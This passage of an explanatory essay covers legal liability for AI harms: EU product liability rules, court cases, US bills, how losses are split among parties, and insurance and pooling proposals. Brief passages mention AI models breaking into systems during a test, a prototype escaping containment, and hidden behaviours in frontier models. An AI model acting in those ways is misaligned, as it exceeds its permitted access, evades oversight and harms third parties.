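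Most people harmed by AI have no such right to a refund. When scan-reading software misses a tumour, the patient usually has to prove negligence or show that the software was a defective product.

### What a victim has to prove

In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a kind of loss the law compensates. Under strict product liability, she must show that a defect made the product unsafe when it left the manufacturer and that the defect injured her, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. In many American states, a claimant who challenges a product's design must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

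It is hard to prove that an AI system is defective because one wrong answer proves little. Even good software misses some tumours, so a patient whose tumour was missed needs error rates from thousands of scans, which the developer usually holds. She may also need an expert with access to the model to show that a better design was possible.

Causation can be even harder to prove. Suppose the software misses 6 of every 100 tumours, and a carefully built version would have missed 4 of those 6. The developer's carelessness caused two missed diagnoses, but none of the six patients can show that hers was one of them. The chance that carelessness caused any one patient's missed diagnosis is one in three, and civil courts normally require more than one in two, so all six lose. If the careless version missed 10 tumours instead, the chance would be 6 in 10. All ten patients could then win, including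 the four whose tumours a carefully built version would also have missed.

Running each scan through a corrected version of the model could show which patients the carelessness harmed. This is possible only if someone has kept the scans and the developer makes the model available.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive makes this evidence easier to get. It covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. It counts software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

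A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. The maker of Matthias's adaptive lift could not avoid liability just because the lift had changed its own settings.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

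- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use and caused the damage.

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. This could reverse the result for the six patients. If they established that the software was defective, the developer would have to show which four tumours a sound version would also have missed, and it has the model needed to do so. It might argue instead that the defect probably made no difference to any particular patient, because four of the six tumours would have been missed anyway. Courts have not yet decided whether that statistic is enough to rebut the presumption.

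A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The delay to the AI Act's high-risk requirements weakens the presumption about safety rules, because until those requirements apply, claimants will have to rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices. A product that has passed an outside review can still be found defective.

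The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, as does a company that substantially modifies the system and then supplies it. The victim can also sue the maker of a defective component, such as the general-purpose model inside a medical product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Distributors and online marketplaces are liable only in limited cases, for example if they cannot identify a supplier within a month. A hospital that only uses the software is not liable under the directive, so the victim would have to sue it for negligence under national law.

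The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A developer can't use this defence merely because it didn't know about the defect or failed to look for it. But the defence could matter for frontier models, because developers can argue that no existing test would have revealed a hidden behaviour. Member states can restrict or remove the defence, so the result may vary between countries.

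The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. That excludes both the bank's customers and a job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software.

### Calls to replace the AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims outside product liability. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It could have helped the rejected job applicant. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

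The proposal would still have required victims to prove fault, which is difficult. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, argued that this would severely undermine compensation claims involving general-purpose AI and recommended strict liability for those systems instead.

The break-ins of 2026 have revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and other members of the European Parliament have argued that gaps in the law leave the public and European businesses without full protection when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

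The Product Liability Directive supports their argument. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. Developers are also not liable for products they never put on the market or into service, which would probably exclude a research prototype that escaped from an internal test.

The AI Act does not replace a right to compensation, because victims do not receive the fines that developers pay under it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents, according to Jahangir. That may be right about prevention, since the Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model.

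### False statements by AI

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google argued that users can check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A company whose search engine lists other people's pages can present itself as an intermediary, but Google's own software wrote these summaries.

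Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. He multiplies an error rate of about 10%, found in tests, by the more than 5 trillion searches people make each year. This overstates the number because not every search produces a summary. He accepts that most of the errors are harmless, but even a small share of them could lead to many claims. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

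A court in the US state of Georgia gave more weight to warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. MacIsaac's case would be stronger than Walters's if he can show that people believed the summary and treated him differently because of it.

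A company that uses a chatbot cannot easily blame the software either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Schneier notes that the airline had called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. By the tribunal's reasoning, the bank could not tell its customers that the agent alone was to blame.

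### Product claims in American courts

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google, which she accused of supplying components for the technology. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families for undisclosed amounts. The families avoided a long trial, but no jury decided whether the app's design was defective, so the 2025 ruling is of only limited help to later claimants.

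A case against Tesla did reach a jury. In 2019 a driver using the company's Autopilot system reached for a phone he had dropped, and his car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a Miami jury set compensation at about $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. Such cases can depend heavily on evidence. Tesla said it did not have important data from the crash, but the claimants' expert recovered the data from the car's computer.

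Job applicants have had some success in suing a developer directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers that use its hiring software. In May 2025 she let claims of age discrimination proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. She has not decided whether the software discriminated. If the agency theory succeeds, a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that only the employer made the decision.

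### Liability bills in Congress

The draft SAFE AI Act would create a broader claim by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, Hashim and colleagues report. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released the text on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs had put more emphasis on fines and emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

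Such a clause would fit the break-ins well. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI for the test and no say in how OpenAI ran it. Under negligence law, Hugging Face would have to show which precaution OpenAI should have taken. If the clause imposes strict liability, it would only have to prove what the models did and what it lost. The bank's case is less certain, because sending a customer's money to the wrong account may not count as an action "against" that customer. A developer might also claim that its model did what a user intended.

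Other proposals have similar aims:

- Under a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, third parties could sue a developer more easily, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators of both parties who want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.
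- The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would treat AI systems as products. The text from the Senate Judiciary Committee also counts a developer as a deployer if it uses its own system.

Federal support for the last of these is uncertain. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws does not address liability for harm from AI products, and that the administration might see the bill as a burden on developers.

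The Future of Life Institute has written two model bills for states. One would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove "negligence, defect, or absence of human control" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The other would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. Strict liability makes most sense for catastrophes, because victims may be unable to reconstruct what went wrong. Victims of smaller losses need it less if they have good access to evidence.

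### Dividing the bank's 10 million dollars

Suppose a court finds the developer 60% responsible for the bank customers' loss, the bank 30% and the reviewer 10%. Suppose also that the law allows claims for financial loss but makes the reviewer immune. The FRONTIER Act would not protect a reviewer from a claim this small, but another law might.

If each party pays only its own share, the developer pays $6 million and the bank pays $3 million. The customers receive $9 million and lose the $1 million that the reviewer does not pay. Florida applies this rule in most negligence cases, which is why Tesla did not have to pay the driver's 67% share.

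A court could instead divide the missing share between the other two parties in proportion to their own shares. The developer has 60 of the remaining 90 percentage points, so it pays two-thirds of the total, or 6.67 million dollars, and the bank pays the other 3.33 million. The customers receive full compensation, but the developer and the bank are paying for someone else's mistake.

The choice of rule matters much more if the developer is bankrupt. When each party pays only its share, the customers receive just the bank's 3 million. Under joint and several liability, they can recover all 10 million from the bank, which will probably get nothing back from the developer. This is hard on the bank, but unlike the customers, it chose the developer and could have checked its finances.

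A contract between the developer and the bank can change who finally bears the loss. Suppose the bank refunds all 10 million dollars and seeks 6.67 million from the developer. If their contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees of 500,000 dollars, the bank bears the other 9.5 million. If the developer instead agreed to indemnify the bank, which means repaying whatever the customers' claims cost the bank, the developer bears all 10 million.

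The table shows the final cost to each party in millions of dollars. The reviewer pays nothing in any of these cases.

| Rule or contract | Developer | Bank | Customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its share | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Missing share spread in proportion | 6.67 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Same, with the developer's liability to the bank limited to 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Same, with the developer indemnifying the bank | 10 | 0 | 10 |
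| Each pays only its share; developer bankrupt | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Joint and several liability; developer bankrupt | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Such a contract normally binds only the companies that sign it, so the customers keep their claims. But it affects how careful each company will be. A developer that can lose only $500,000 has little financial reason to spend $1 million on testing foreign payments, even if the tests would probably prevent the whole loss. The bank could limit the size of the agent's transfers or demand those tests before signing. A large bank may have the bargaining power to demand them, but a small business using a frontier model probably does not.

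The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. It would also allow joint and several liability for developers, distributors and deployers, and would divide the cost among them according to how much each contributed. The strict liability bill contains a similar ban on indemnities for catastrophes. Such bans are easier to justify for catastrophes and for small customers than for the bank. A bank that accepts more of the risk for a lower price may fully understand the trade, and may be better able than the developer to limit the transfers.

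### Insurers in place of paid reviewers

None of these rules helps victims if the companies cannot pay. Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and having insurers take over the job the FRONTIER Act gives to IVOs. An insurer would assess the developer, set a premium and require it to fix problems as a condition of cover. The insurer could hire the same experts as an IVO, or pay an outside evaluator. If it insured a dangerous developer at too low a premium, it would have to pay the claims itself.

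Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent, as do supporters of IVOs. Fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Car insurers similarly fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Weil argues that the government would need less technical expertise under his plan, because insurers would judge the models while the government set the minimum cover and checked that insurers could pay.

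A policy would cover the developer's whole business for a year, not one model. Routine updates would fall under the existing policy, but a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights would require a new assessment. This is more practical than a certificate that lapses with every update, though the insurer would still have to notice when a supposedly routine update had made the model dangerous.

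#### Whether insurers can set a price

Critics doubt that insurers can price a risk with so little history. Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, not an exact probability, and that they insured satellites before any record of satellite losses existed. Insurers could charge a developer more when its systems are hard to evaluate, which would give it a reason to be open with them.

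Insurers already sell some AI cover. According to Weil, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber insurers cover security failures and fraud involving AI. These policies show that insurers can price limited and fairly common losses, but they are weaker evidence that insurers can price the failure of a frontier model.

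Other insurers are withdrawing. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its business policies. Insurers are cautious partly because thousands of customers may use the same model. A car insurer can expect most of its drivers to have no accident on a given day, but one faulty update to an AI agent could lead every bank using it to claim at once. If the law required cover and no insurer would sell it, developers would have to stop work or persuade the government to insure them. Weil accepts that an unaffordable premium should make a developer slow down or change direction, but insurers may refuse to sell cover because they know too little about the risk, as well as because the risk is high.

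#### Losses too large to insure

Weil concedes that the premium would not reflect the worst disasters. If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing 100 billion dollars of damage, the expected loss is 100 million dollars a year. But an insurer with 2 billion dollars of capital can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only 2 million a year, and competition could push the premium for this risk far below the expected harm. Like a reviewer that risks only its fee and reputation, the insurer would lose far less than the disaster would cost. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the extreme risks.

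His plan is therefore a better replacement for paid reviewers where losses resemble the bank's than where they resemble the FRONTIER Act's catastrophes. He also argues that stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce both kinds of risk. That is plausible for break-ins, but an insurer might never save enough money from a precaution against a very rare danger to justify requiring it.

The nuclear industry deals with large losses by making operators pay for each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, money for victims comes in three stages:

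1. Each large nuclear plant carries 500 million dollars of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about 158 million dollars per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, this adds roughly 15 billion.
3. Above that total, the law limits the industry's liability, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims.

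The insurance also covers suppliers and others who may be liable for the accident, so victims can collect from one source without first working out which company was at fault. A similar pool for AI could pay the share of an immune or bankrupt party, so the bank's customers would still receive the million that was the reviewer's share.

Weil suggests making every frontier developer liable for part of the harm from any catastrophe that one of them causes. This would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators did set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, though the accident itself gave them several reasons to do so. AI companies compete more directly than nuclear operators, and might be reluctant to show inspectors how their models work. Sharing liability can also weaken a careless developer's incentive to improve safety,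 because its careful rivals pay much of the compensation.

The pool would also be small compared with the cost of the worst disasters. If six developers each contributed up to 5 billion dollars, it would hold at most 30 billion. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars, more than 500 times as much. The government could cover part of the gap, as it does for terrorism under a programme that limits total payments to 100 billion dollars a year. But taxpayers would then bear risks that developers created.

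Because nobody could pay for the largest disasters, Weil would have courts punish near misses. If a developer's carelessness caused a small loss but could easily have caused an enormous one, a jury could award punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The developer would pay while it still had money and the courts still worked. The main legal obstacle is *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), in which the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a model that could have destroyed a power grid did $1 million of damage before staff stopped it, that limit would normally keep punitive damages below $10 million.
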